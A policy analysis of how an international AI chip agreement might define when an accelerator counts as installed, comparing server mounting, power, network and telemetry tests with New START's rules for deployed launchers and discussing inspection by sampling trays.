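# Defining an installed AI accelerator: server mounting, power, network connection or telemetry

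## Why a chip limit must say when a chip is installed

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, which is why several proposed international agreements on AI would have governments register or restrict these chips. Any such agreement needs a counting rule. For example, the parties must decide whether a finished rack of 72 GPUs in a data hall, with no network cables connected to it, counts as 72 chips in service or none.

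Whether a chip is installed often makes no difference. A cap on all the chips a country owns, for example, covers them wherever they are. The distinction matters when installed chips, which count as part of working computing capacity, face a different limit or reporting duty from stored chips, which an owner holds outside that count. Suppose there is a cap of one million installed chips and no cap on stored ones. A country that runs 950,000 chips and has another 1,000 racks of 72 chips each waiting for cables is 50,000 under the cap if the waiting racks count as stored, and 22,000 over it if they count as installed.

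A chip might count as installed once it sits in a server, once it draws power, once it joins a high-bandwidth network, or once it sends status data (telemetry) to whoever keeps the count. Understanding when these four tests give different results requires some knowledge of the hardware in the rack.

### Inside the rack

The rack in the example is a real product, the GB300 NVL72. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, the rack's basic unit is the compute tray, a flat server that slides into the rack and holds four GPUs and two general-purpose processors. Eighteen compute trays hold the 72 GPUs. Nine more trays hold only switches, which pass data between the GPUs. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, also lists six or eight power shelves and rates the whole rack at 135 kilowatts.

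Three networks meet in this rack, and "without network cables" means something different for each of them.

The scale-up network, which Nvidia calls NVLink, connects the 72 GPUs so tightly that software can treat them as one very large processor. It runs through a copper backplane at the rear and, in Lenovo's version, stays entirely within the rack. Each GPU has 18 links of 50 gigabytes per second, for a total of 900 gigabytes per second. The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Each GPU connects to it through one adapter that carries up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of its NVLink speed. Operators use a slow, separate management network to switch trays on, monitor their temperature and find faults. It connects to a small controller in each tray that works even while the main processors are off. The rack has two switches dedicated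 to this network.

So a rack with no cables running to it may still have its fastest network, the backplane, in place, although Lenovo notes that some customers' racks come without one. Given power and cooling, each tray could compute with its own four GPUs. Whether all 72 could work as one machine also depends on Ethernet. According to NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025), which covers racks with this layout, the trays move data over the backplane but coordinate memory sharing over ordinary Ethernet, for which the management network is enough. A rack whose trays already connect to its own management switches therefore seems to have what it needs, while one with no Ethernet would amount to 18 separate four-GPU servers.

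### From packaged chip to first workload

A chip passes through many hands before it reaches that data hall. Server makers number the stages of assembly, and GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* gives the usual meanings. L6 is a bare server with a chassis, motherboard and power supply, but perhaps no GPUs yet. L10 is a complete server, with GPUs, memory, storage and network cards, that the maker has booted and stress-tested. L11 is a complete rack, with its switches, power distribution, cooling pipes and cables. At L12, the maker joins several racks into a cluster and tests how they communicate.

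Naming one of these levels in a treaty would not be enough to define when a chip is installed. GIGABYTE warns that the scope of the levels varies with the manufacturer, and Exxact's *EXX Integration Infrastructure* defines L12 as "Logistics & Deployment", a delivery service. The levels also don't specify where the work happens. GIGABYTE can complete L12 in its factory and then ship the cluster, and Supermicro advertises clusters that arrive tested under heavy load, with the customer's software already on them.

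The table sets out the usual order of events and the point at which each test could start the count.

| Step | What happens | Tests that could start the count |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | The chip leaves the packaging plant as a loose part | None |
| Board assembly | The maker fixes chips to a circuit board; a GB300 board carries two GPUs and one general-purpose processor | None |
| Server (L10) | Boards go into a compute tray, which the maker boots and tests | Mounting; power and telemetry for as long as testing lasts |
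| Rack (L11) | Trays, switches and power shelves go into a rack | Network, if scale-up links are enough |
| Shipment | The rack travels switched off | None; power and telemetry lapse |
| Placement | The rack takes its place in the data hall | Mounting, if the rule requires a declared site |
| Power and cooling | Technicians connect electricity and coolant | Power |
| Network cabling (L12) | Technicians connect the management and scale-out networks | Telemetry; network, if it takes scale-out links |
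| Acceptance tests | The operator checks every GPU and link | None |
| First workload | The chips run a job | None |

A chip can pass all four tests before it leaves the factory. A cluster on Supermicro's test floor is mounted in servers, powered, networked and able to return status data, but the maker then switches it off and ships it. To describe a country's working capacity, the tests also need a condition about location. The natural one is that the chip occupies a position, meaning a place in a declared data hall built to hold an accelerator. With that condition, the usual sequence on site is mounting, then power, then telemetry and the scale-out network, though a technician can plug in the network cables before the power.

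A single step in the table can itself have several stages. In the NVIDIA guide's procedure for starting a rack from cold, the operator first turns on the power shelves, then waits at least two minutes for the management controllers to start and at least two more for the switch trays, and only then turns on the compute trays one by one through their controllers. During this wait the rack draws power, and its controllers can respond over the management network once they have started, but no GPU is running. Some factory diagnostics for the complete rack require this state. After the compute trays start, the operator confirms that each GPU has registered on NVLink and that all 18 of its links are up, and can then run a test that copies data among all 72 GPUs.

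Cloud companies closely track the time between a chip's arrival on site and its going live, which they call dock-to-live time. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had cut this time for new GPUs by nearly 50% in its largest regions over the previous fiscal year, but it didn't give the number of days. According to the trade outlet BTW Media, a delivered GPU waits for racks, networking, cooling, power, testing and software acceptance before it goes live.

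The longer chips wait between delivery and service, the more of them are in dispute. If deliveries are steady, the number of chips waiting equals daily deliveries multiplied by the days each chip waits. A hypothetical operator that receives 1,000 chips a day and needs 30 days to bring them into service always has about 30,000 chips that it has received but cannot yet use. If it needed only 15 days, it would have about 15,000. Any growing fleet will therefore always have some chips in dispute, and the number depends on how quickly the operator brings chips into service as well as on how many it buys.

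### What existing rules count

Lawmakers and researchers have mostly counted things other than installed chips. In the threshold approach described in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, the parties name the chip types to track and set an amount of computing, in total operations or operations per second, above which a violation becomes possible. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with a registry of who holds each advanced chip. Each chip gets a unique identity, and makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends gathering existing chips into fewer sites and making large providers report where their AI data centres are.

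The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its unit is the cluster, which it defines as any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips can form a cluster just by being in the same place. One example in the draft is the GB200 NVL72, an earlier rack with the same layout as the uncabled rack, so the uncabled rack counts in full. Broken and surplus chips also count, and the parties must treat them as functional until inspectors certify their destruction.

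So Scher and colleagues hardly need a definition of "installed" to determine the size of a country's holdings, but they do need one for their draft's article on chip production. That article has inspectors follow all new chips from the factory "until they are installed in declared CCCs" (covered chip clusters), and none of the draft's 20 definitions covers "installed". If a rack has reached the data hall but nobody has connected it, the draft leaves unclear whether the inspectors have finished their job.

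American export controls have also used the word "installed". In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs those controls, issued its AI Diffusion rule, which limited the computing power that many countries could import. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* refers to "country installed base allocations", but the agency counted exports and re-exports against them. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, an exception for small orders, a single recipient could take chips up to a fixed total of computing power each calendar year, equal to about 1,700 H100s. A chip still in its crate used up as much of either allowance as a chip in use. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct.

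European law comes closer, although its purpose is energy reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with an "installed information technology power demand" of at least 500 kilowatts. The regulation, which has changed since its adoption, defines that phrase as the summed nominal power demand of the networks, servers and storage equipment installed in the computer room. It leaves "installed" itself undefined, and the gap can decide a case. Put three GB300 racks to work at Lenovo's rating of 135 kilowatts each and the total is 405. Stand a fourth beside them without cables and the total is either still 405 or 540, so that the operator's duty to report turns on the missing definition. (A real hall would have other equipment in it, which shifts the numbers without settling the question.)

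None of these provisions defines when a single chip becomes installed. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, has the right kind of definition, under which a launcher generally counts as deployed when it contains a missile.

### Four criteria for a test

What should a good test for chips do? Four criteria seem to matter most, and they pull against each other.

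A test for whether a chip is installed should track whether it can compute, because that ability is the reason to limit it. A test can count too many chips or too few. Counting all chips in servers includes those in a tray with no coolant, which cannot run for long. But counting only chips on the scale-out network leaves out those in a powered rack that is working by itself.

Another state must also be able to check the result. Scher and colleagues think that footprint and power draw reveal data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100), and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. But finding a data centre does not establish the status of each chip in it. For that, inspectors have to go inside or rely on data from the owner's equipment, and an owner who wants a lower count has a motive to tamper with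 the data.

Another criterion is reversal time, the time it takes to turn a chip that counted as stored into one that does useful work. If a chip counts as stored merely because its rack is off, reversal takes about four minutes of prescribed waits before the compute trays can start, plus the start-up checks. A loose chip in a warehouse still needs a board, a server, a rack and a place to put it. The shorter the reversal time, the less the other side can rely on a low count of installed chips. Scher and colleagues raise a related worry when they propose limits on annual chip production, which is that a stockpile shortens the time a state would need to reach superintelligence after quitting the agreement. This criterion conflicts with the first because an owner can use a command to change the result of a test that follows actual computing very closely, such as whether the chip is running a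 job at this moment.

The last criterion is that the test give one answer for every chip, so that two inspectors with the same facts reach the same total. A definition can easily fail this criterion when it is applied to spare parts. Lenovo recommends that buyers who want repairs by the next business day keep spare trays on site, equal to about 2% of their order. For an order of 100 racks, that means 36 spare compute trays containing 144 GPUs. Each tray is a complete server stored on a shelf, so its GPUs count as installed if the treaty says "mounted in a server" but not if it says "mounted in a rack". If the treaty says only "mounted", inspectors could disagree about whether to count them.

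## How New START decides that a launcher is deployed

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. Crews take missiles out of silos and submarines for maintenance, so a country usually has some missiles without launchers and some launchers without missiles. In New START, the United States and Russia set one limit for deployed weapons and a higher limit for deployed and non-deployed weapons together, so they had to define "deployed" exactly. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026.

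The treaty covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. A launcher is the underground silo, large truck or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. A bomber has no separate launcher and counts as a unit in itself.

### A missile in a launcher, with exceptions

The definitions are in Part One of the treaty's Protocol, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a report for the US Congress, covers the main ones. The Protocol defines an ICBM launcher by its function, as "a device intended or used to contain, prepare for launch ...". It is deployed if it contains an ICBM and does not belong to an excepted class. The definitions for submarines and bombers have a similar structure.

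| Item | Deployed if | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launcher | It contains an ICBM | Test launchers, training launchers, launchers at space launch facilities |
| Submarine launch tube | It is on an operational submarine and contains a missile | Tubes intended for testing or training |
| Missile | It is in a deployed launcher | None of its own |
| Heavy bomber | It has the equipment for nuclear weapons | Test bombers, bombers at repair or production sites |

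A launcher or missile that does not meet its test for being deployed counts as non-deployed, and so does anything covered by an exception. A heavy bomber without nuclear equipment does not count at all.

A missile launcher thus counts as deployed if it contains a missile, unless an exception excludes it because of its purpose or location. The missile's readiness does not matter. A silo containing a missile is deployed even if a fault would prevent the missile from flying that day. An identical missile in a test silo is non-deployed, even if it is in perfect order.

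New START's negotiators based the test for bombers on the aircraft's equipment because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. If the test had required weapons on board, no bomber would have counted as deployed. The negotiators also agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead, although it can carry many more.

Christopher Ford found the definitions "a bit circular" in New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*. A non-deployed launcher is one without a deployed missile in it, a deployed missile is one in a deployed launcher, and the treaty doesn't define "deployed" by itself. The circularity seems harmless, because a deployed launcher only has to contain any ICBM, so an inspector can classify the launcher first and then the missile.

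Critics also worried that Russia could put missiles on railway cars and leave the launchers out of the count. The Protocol describes a mobile launcher as the launching mechanism plus the "self-propelled device" that carries it, and a railway car is not self-propelled. The Congressional Research Service concludes that these launchers would have counted anyway, because the broader definition of an ICBM launcher covers any device used to launch an ICBM. A chip rule that described today's racks too closely would lead to the same argument when the next design came out.

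The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which New START superseded, limited deployed strategic warheads but left each country to decide which warheads counted as deployed. The United States counted bomber weapons stored near the bombers at their bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were on the aircraft. Scher and colleagues' draft does not define "installed", so two governments could similarly disagree about whether a rack in a crate next to its data hall is installed.

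### Why spare missiles had no limit

New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including non-deployed ones. Both countries had met these limits by February 2018. The treaty did not limit the number of missiles outside launchers.

Ford objected that the treaty allowed unlimited reloads, but a spare missile is of little use without a launcher. A country with 700 deployed weapons could have at most 100 further launchers and bombers, so if it abandoned the treaty, it could quickly load at most 100 more missiles, however many it had in storage. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), the 800 limit was meant to reduce the potential for "breakout", a rapid expansion beyond the treaty's limits. The two sides also agreed to prohibit systems for "rapid reload". START I, the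 1991 treaty that preceded New START, had defined that term by a threshold for reversal time, as refilling a silo in under 12 hours or a mobile launcher in under four.

The countries also tracked spare missiles. Each missile had a unique identifier, usually its serial number, and a shared database recorded its location. Spare missiles could be kept only at certain kinds of site, such as storage, repair and production facilities, and could spend no more than 30 days in transit. If one side spotted a missile somewhere other than its listed location, the other side was in violation. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, eight of them at sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

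New START could omit a limit on spare missiles partly because it limited launchers, and partly because a secret Russian stockpile seemed unlikely in 2010. START I had limited spare missiles for mobile launchers to 250, at a time when the Soviet Union was producing dozens of new missiles each year. By 2010 Russia was adding fewer than ten a year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the United States had kept count of Russia's mobile missiles for 15 years. The Service also doubted that Russian crews, who had never practised reloading launchers in the field, could do so during a nuclear war.

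### A submarine in overhaul under two treaties

START I took a simpler approach to counting. It treated every silo as deployed, apart from those for testing, training and space launch, and did the same for every launch tube on a submarine that had entered the water. It then assumed that each of these launchers contained a missile, and that each missile carried the number of warheads listed for its type. Even after a crew removed a missile, the treaty considered it to be still inside until another took its place. (Mobile launchers had to contain a missile, or at least be considered to.)

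Under START I, an American Ohio-class submarine in overhaul with all its missiles ashore still counted as 24 deployed missiles, one for each tube the Navy had built into it. It also counted as 192 warheads, at the eight per missile that the treaty applied to some submarines of this class. Under New START, after the Navy had disabled four of its tubes, the same submarine counted as 20 launchers toward the limit of 800 but added nothing to the count of deployed missiles or warheads. Its missiles counted as spares, which both sides tracked but did not limit.

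According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the 14 American submarines counted as 280 launchers under New START, of which at most 240 were deployed, assuming that two submarines were in overhaul. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* puts the actual number deployed at 220, based on the last data that the United States released under the treaty. The other 60 launchers were empty.

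START I's assumption gave stranger results for weapons that had permanently changed their role. The United States had converted four submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but the treaty still counted them as carrying 96 nuclear missiles with 768 warheads because their missile compartments remained in place.

The older rule was easier to check, because a country only had to count launchers and look up how many warheads to assign to each, but it overstated how many warheads were there. New START's count was more accurate but relied on each side's declarations, which inspectors tested by choosing a missile at random and checking its warheads. A chip treaty would face the same choice between assuming every position is full and finding out which ones are.

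### Empty silos and reversible conversions

Under START I, an empty silo counted as if it held a missile until its owner destroyed the silo by digging it out to a depth of eight metres or blowing it up to a depth of six. The United States had 100 such silos, empty since 2005 or 2008. New START offered two cheaper options. An owner could remove the missile and keep the silo usable. The silo then counted toward the overall limit of 800 but no longer toward the deployed limit of 700. The United States did this with 50 Minuteman III silos. The owner could instead disable the silo, for example by filling it with gravel, so that it counted toward neither limit. The Air Force planned to use gravel for the 100 silos that were already empty.

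More serious disputes arose over weapons that stayed in service but no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. New START let each country devise its own procedure for converting a bomber or disabling a launcher. The country might have to demonstrate the procedure to the other side, but the other side had no right to reject it.

Russia objected to how the United States used this freedom. The defence news site TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* describes the case of the B-52 bomber, of which the Air Force has 76. To make 30 of them conventional, technicians removed a switch that enables nuclear weapons and its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch's return, took out cable connectors and capped the wires. In a 2018 letter, Russia complained that the United States could easily undo this. It had similar complaints about the submarines,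 where the Navy had sealed four tubes on each and removed some internal parts. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* adds that Russian officials doubted they could regularly check that the tubes remained disabled. In 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington said that his government would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with these concerns. (The two countries did extend it in 2021.)

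The 56 tubes (four on each of 14 submarines) and the 30 bombers total 86, more than a tenth of the limit of 800.

Later events support Russia's technical point about the bombers. After the treaty expired, the Air Force command responsible for them told TWZ that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it. A former B-52 pilot thought the necessary wiring was probably still in place. Congressman Adam Smith expected the work to be expensive, but *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reports a figure that is very small by military standards.

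The evidence on the submarines is less clear. In February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had begun to put more missiles on some of them. But in October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still listed 20 operational tubes per submarine, so the Navy may not have reopened any closed tubes.

The treaty set no minimum time for reversing a conversion, so none of this means that the United States broke it. A chip treaty that stopped counting chips after their owner disabled them would face the same objection unless it set a minimum time for re-enabling them.

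### What has followed the treaty

Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the main numerical limits for a year after expiry, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States wanted a new agreement instead.

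Nothing has replaced the treaty since. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months, a period that would have ended in August. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

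On November 19, at a summit in Shenzhen, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). So as of early December 2026, New START's definitions bind nobody. They are still a useful model because two rival governments agreed on them and applied them for years.

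### Two ways to apply the definition to chips

One way to apply New START's rule to AI chips is to treat a position in a data hall as the launcher and the chip as the missile. A chip is then installed when it occupies a position. A second, higher limit covers all positions, including empty ones. Chips in a warehouse are like spare missiles, which the parties register and inspect but do not limit. Computing capacity corresponds to warheads, because the chip in a position can be more or less powerful, just as a missile can carry more or fewer warheads.

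The country in the earlier example has 950,000 running chips, 72,000 more in uncabled racks and a limit of one million installed chips. If the uncabled racks are in position in the data hall, the country has 1,022,000 filled positions and is over the limit. The missing cables don't change the count, just as a silo holding a faulty missile still counts as deployed. If the racks are still in a warehouse, the count is 950,000. The treaty might also limit total positions, filled and empty, to about 1,143,000, using the same ratio of 800 to 700. The country could then have at most 193,000 empty positions, so it could quickly add no more than 193,000 chips from its warehouses.

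The other way is to treat the cluster as the launcher. This has some appeal because a chip outside a cluster contributes little to training a leading model, just as a missile beside its silo contributes little to an attack. If only chips in working clusters counted as installed, the 72,000 chips in uncabled racks would count as stored.

Counting whole clusters is difficult because a cluster, unlike a silo, can be partly full. One with room for 10,000 chips may have only 6,000 and still be able to train a large model. The parties would have to agree on how full a cluster must be to count as deployed, and an owner could stay just below that level. The closest equivalent in New START is a submarine, and the negotiators counted each of its tubes separately. A submarine with missiles in 12 of its 20 tubes had 12 deployed launchers. Positions seem the better unit for the same reason, although a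 treaty could still use cluster size to decide which sites to cover.

The treaty's exceptions based on location work well for chips. A cluster on a manufacturer's test floor, for example, could be exempt because of where it is, like a bomber at a production site. Exceptions based on purpose are riskier, because a chip that its owner reserves for testing can do the same work as any other. New START had this problem with test bombers, so it limited each country to ten and restricted them to flight test centres.

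### Where the analogy fails

The most obvious difference between launchers and AI chips is how many there are. Twelve GB300 racks hold 864 GPUs, more than the total number of launchers and bombers New START allowed each country. Inspectors could confirm a list of a few hundred missiles by visiting bases and reading identifiers. With a million chips, they would have to check only a sample or rely on equipment to count the chips.

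Silos are also fixed, and satellites can see them. Satellites can't see the positions inside a data hall, and a technician can move a compute tray from one rack to another without anyone outside knowing. Chips are therefore more like mobile missiles, which worried American negotiators in the 1980s because satellites could lose track of them. To address this, START I required monitors at the missile factory's gates, records of serial numbers and notice of movements. Scher and colleagues' proposal to track new chips from the factory has the same logic.

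The case for leaving spares unlimited is weaker for chips than for missiles. New START could leave spare missiles unlimited because it limited launchers and few new missiles were being made. AI chips are made in far larger numbers, and a stored chip may already be installed in much of the equipment it needs to run, which is the equivalent of a launcher. A spare compute tray, for example, needs only power, cooling and some network connections to do useful work. A limit on positions would therefore keep stored chips out of use only if inspectors could also find undeclared sites with enough power and cooling to run them. Otherwise the owner could secretly build a second data hall and install the stored chips there.

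Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a count of missiles. A single hidden missile could destroy a city, whereas a hidden tray of four GPUs would hardly change a country's computing capacity. How much error is tolerable depends on whether the missing chips are spread out. In a count of a million chips, a 1% error is 10,000 chips, which could be a few forgotten trays at each of many sites or one large undeclared cluster.

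## Counting a chip when it is mounted in a server

In the simplest version of the mounting test, a chip counts as installed from when someone fixes it in a server until someone removes it, whether or not the server has electricity, coolant or network cables. An inspector can apply this test mostly by looking. But "mounted in a server" could describe several stages in a chip's life, and how long a chip spends at each depends largely on the product's design.

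### Four versions of the test

The loosest version of this definition counts a chip as installed once it is on a circuit board. That is too early to be useful, because makers fix nearly every AI chip to a board before they sell it. A card that plugs into a slot in an ordinary server is a small circuit board with a GPU soldered to it, so it would count as installed while still in a sealed box. Requiring a socket instead of solder doesn't help much, because in many eight-GPU servers each GPU sits on its own module, which plugs into a larger board. The treaty would have to specify which of the two connections matters.

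A stricter version would count a chip only if its server is complete, but an owner could avoid the count by removing a small part. The *DGX GB200 Service Manual* (NVIDIA, 2025) explains how to replace a cache drive in a compute tray: the technician powers down the tray, presses a button and pulls a lever. An owner could remove one drive from every tray and declare the chips stored. It would be safer to count a chip once it is in a server built to run it, even if other parts are missing, much as New START counted missiles whether or not they worked.

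Of the two remaining versions, one requires the server to be in a rack, and the other requires that rack to be at a declared site. The table applies all four versions to chips in different places.

| Where the chip is | On a board | In a server | In a rack | In a rack at a declared site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card in its box | Installed | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| Eight-GPU board awaiting a server | Installed | Stored | Stored | Stored |
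| Spare compute tray on a shelf | Installed | Installed | Stored | Stored |
| GB300 rack in a warehouse | Installed | Installed | Installed | Stored |
| GB300 rack in the data hall, no power | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |

### Cards and rack-scale systems

A company can buy plug-in cards separately, leave them in their boxes for months and fit them into servers when it needs them. The GPUs in a rack-scale system usually arrive already mounted in their trays, and the buyer has little reason to handle them. NVIDIA's manual lists just three parts that customers can obtain and replace in their own data centres: power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and cache drives. For anything else, customers are to contact NVIDIA's support staff.

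A buyer of rack-scale systems rarely owns a GPU that isn't mounted in a server. Under the plain version of the test, almost all of its chips would count as installed on the day they arrived, so a cap on installed chips would be close to a cap on all chips owned. Some governments may want that, but they could get it with a simpler rule.

The plain test can also give a higher count to the owner who is further from using its chips. Suppose one owner has 10,000 cards in boxes, next to 1,250 running servers with eight empty slots each. At five minutes a card, 20 technicians could fit them all in about 42 working hours. Another owner has 139 GB300 racks in a warehouse but no data hall with enough power for them, and may need a year or more to build one. The plain test counts zero chips for the first owner and 10,008 for the second.

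It would help to count empty slots toward a second, higher limit, as New START did with empty launchers. The card owner's 10,000 empty slots would then be recorded, and the other side would know how quickly the number of mounted chips could rise.

The plain version still has an advantage. If finished racks count in full, an owner close to its cap has a reason to leave spare chips at an earlier stage of assembly, for example as boards that still need trays and racks. Those chips would take longer to bring into use, which is what the other side wants from a stored chip. This is only a guess, but I doubt many buyers would accept partly assembled hardware, because they want the maker to assemble and test it first.

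Amazon's recent purchases show how many chips the choice of version can affect. In October 2026 Business Insider described internal emails about a process called Early Rack Receipt, in which Amazon's cloud division takes ownership of finished GB300 racks before they reach a data centre. Previously it had waited until delivery, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). The division expected about $5 billion worth of racks in August and about $3 billion worth in each month after that. Some sites had space for more racks but too little power to turn them on, so the racks went to warehouses, and at least one team lacked "a clear forecasted path" for getting them into data centres (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*). Amazon replied that it regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites and that this is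 common practice. It also denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan for the racks, according to SecurityDog (2026), in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*. At an assumed price of $4 million a rack, the August order would come to 1,250 racks, or 90,000 GPUs. Each rack stored in a warehouse adds 72 chips to the count under the plain version and none if the rule requires a declared data hall. If such storage is as routine as Amazon says, a treaty has to treat it as a normal situation.

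### Inspecting 100,000 chips

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. The obstacle is getting governments and companies to let them in.

Inspectors need to know the layout of each kind of rack before they count its chips. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes a version of Nvidia's 72-GPU system that Meta spread over two racks, with two GPUs in each compute tray instead of four. A rack with 18 compute trays therefore holds 72 GPUs in Nvidia's design and 36 in Meta's. An owner who passed off Nvidia's design as Meta's could hide half its chips from an inspector who counted only trays.

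With Nvidia's layout, 100,000 GPUs fill 25,000 compute trays in about 1,390 racks. New START allowed at most ten inspectors on a team, according to the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, *New START ABA*. If ten inspectors worked separately and each took 30 seconds to read a tray's serial number, they would finish in about 21 hours, or three working days.

But a label on the outside proves only that the tray is there. An owner who wanted to equip a secret site could remove the boards from some trays and leave the empty trays in the rack. To rule this out, someone has to shut down, disconnect and open each tray. If that takes 20 minutes per tray, ten inspectors would need more than 100 working days to open all 25,000 trays.

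The inspectors can open a random sample instead. Suppose the owner has emptied 1% of the trays, which is 250 trays or 1,000 GPUs. The chance that a randomly chosen tray is intact is 0.99, so the chance that 300 of them are all intact is about 0.99^300, or 5%. Opening 300 trays therefore gives the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one empty tray, and it takes them ten hours. If the owner has emptied only 25 trays, they must open about 2,800 to have the same chance. That takes 12 days, which is hardly worthwhile for 100 GPUs.

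The owner loses some computing time. NVIDIA recommends a stress test of about 20 minutes after servicing, so each tray might be out of use for an hour. A job that runs across all 72 GPUs in a rack could stop as well. If the 300 trays were all in different racks, the loss would be at most 21,600 GPU-hours, a little under 1% of the site's daily capacity. Secrecy is likely to be a bigger objection than lost time. Scher and colleagues suggest that more sensitive sites might rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

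Seals would save inspectors from opening the same trays again. Sealing every tray would take 25,000 seals at this site alone, more than the roughly 23,000 that Scher and colleagues cite for nuclear facilities. Sealing each rack instead would take only about 1,390, but technicians would break the seal whenever they repaired a tray. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a less demanding routine for monitoring devices, which involves keeping them in enclosures that show signs of tampering and regularly inspecting a random sample. The same routine could work for compute trays.

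However, the enclosures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* protect the inspectors' own equipment. An owner might object more strongly to seals on servers that its technicians have to open.

Photographs take even less work. Photographing each rack once from the front and once from the back takes about 2,800 pictures for the site, and comparing them with the previous set shows which positions have been filled since the last visit. The pictures can't show whether there is anything behind a tray's front panel.

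Inspectors should search different places depending on the version of the test. An owner usually wants a low count, so under the plain version it has a motive to declare mounted chips as loose, and inspectors should check the storerooms. If the rule requires a declared site, the owner's best chance of cheating is to use an undeclared data hall. Extra chips could also be hidden in a declared hall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking for these by comparing the site's power draw with what its declared chips should use, although this check would miss racks that are switched off.

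### Is a server a launcher or a canister?

Of the four tests, mounting comes closest to New START's wording, under which a launcher is deployed if it "contains" a missile. The treaty's test is whether the missile is in a launcher, but many missiles are also transported and stored in launch canisters, from which crews can fire them. The parties agreed to treat each canister as containing a missile from the time it first left the factory until someone launched the missile or removed it for elimination. A missile in a canister at a depot was therefore counted under the treaty, but as non-deployed.

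The case for treating a server as a launcher is that it holds the chip, supplies it with data and instructions, and is where the computing happens, much as a launcher holds a missile, prepares it and fires it. The comparison works best for servers that take plug-in cards. These servers can stay in their racks for years while technicians add and remove cards, and they often have their own power supplies and fans.

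On the other hand, a missile can also be fired from its canister, and that alone doesn't make the canister a launcher. The American analysis of the treaty counts the "liner" that held the American Peacekeeper missile in its silo as part of the launcher, because crews did not store or transport the missile in it. By that standard, a compute tray is a canister, because the GPU is shipped and stored in the tray before it computes there. The tray also depends on the rack for power and coolant, and since the rack often travels fully assembled, it looks like a larger canister.

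In rack-scale systems, the server is more like a missile's canister than its launcher. The launcher corresponds to the position in the data hall, which stays put and provides electricity and cooling. Counting every mounted chip as installed would be like a version of New START that counted every missile in a depot as deployed because it was in its canister.

The treaty's presumption about canisters is worth copying, though. A chip treaty could treat every compute tray as containing its full number of GPUs from the day it leaves the factory until inspectors see someone remove them. An owner could not then lower the national total by secretly emptying trays, but inspectors would still need their random sample to discover that the GPUs had gone somewhere else.

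### Adding a declared site

Counting a chip as installed only when its server occupies a position in a declared data hall would reduce most of these problems. Amazon's racks would count as stored while they were in a warehouse, and so would a spare tray on a shelf.

The obvious way to cheat would be to run servers at undeclared sites. If the treaty banned servers from those sites, as New START did with missiles and launchers, a server found at one would be a violation even if nobody had turned it on. New START's inspectors could also visit sites that a country had removed from its declaration, to check that they were not back in use. Chip inspectors would want the same right to visit data halls that an owner says it has closed.

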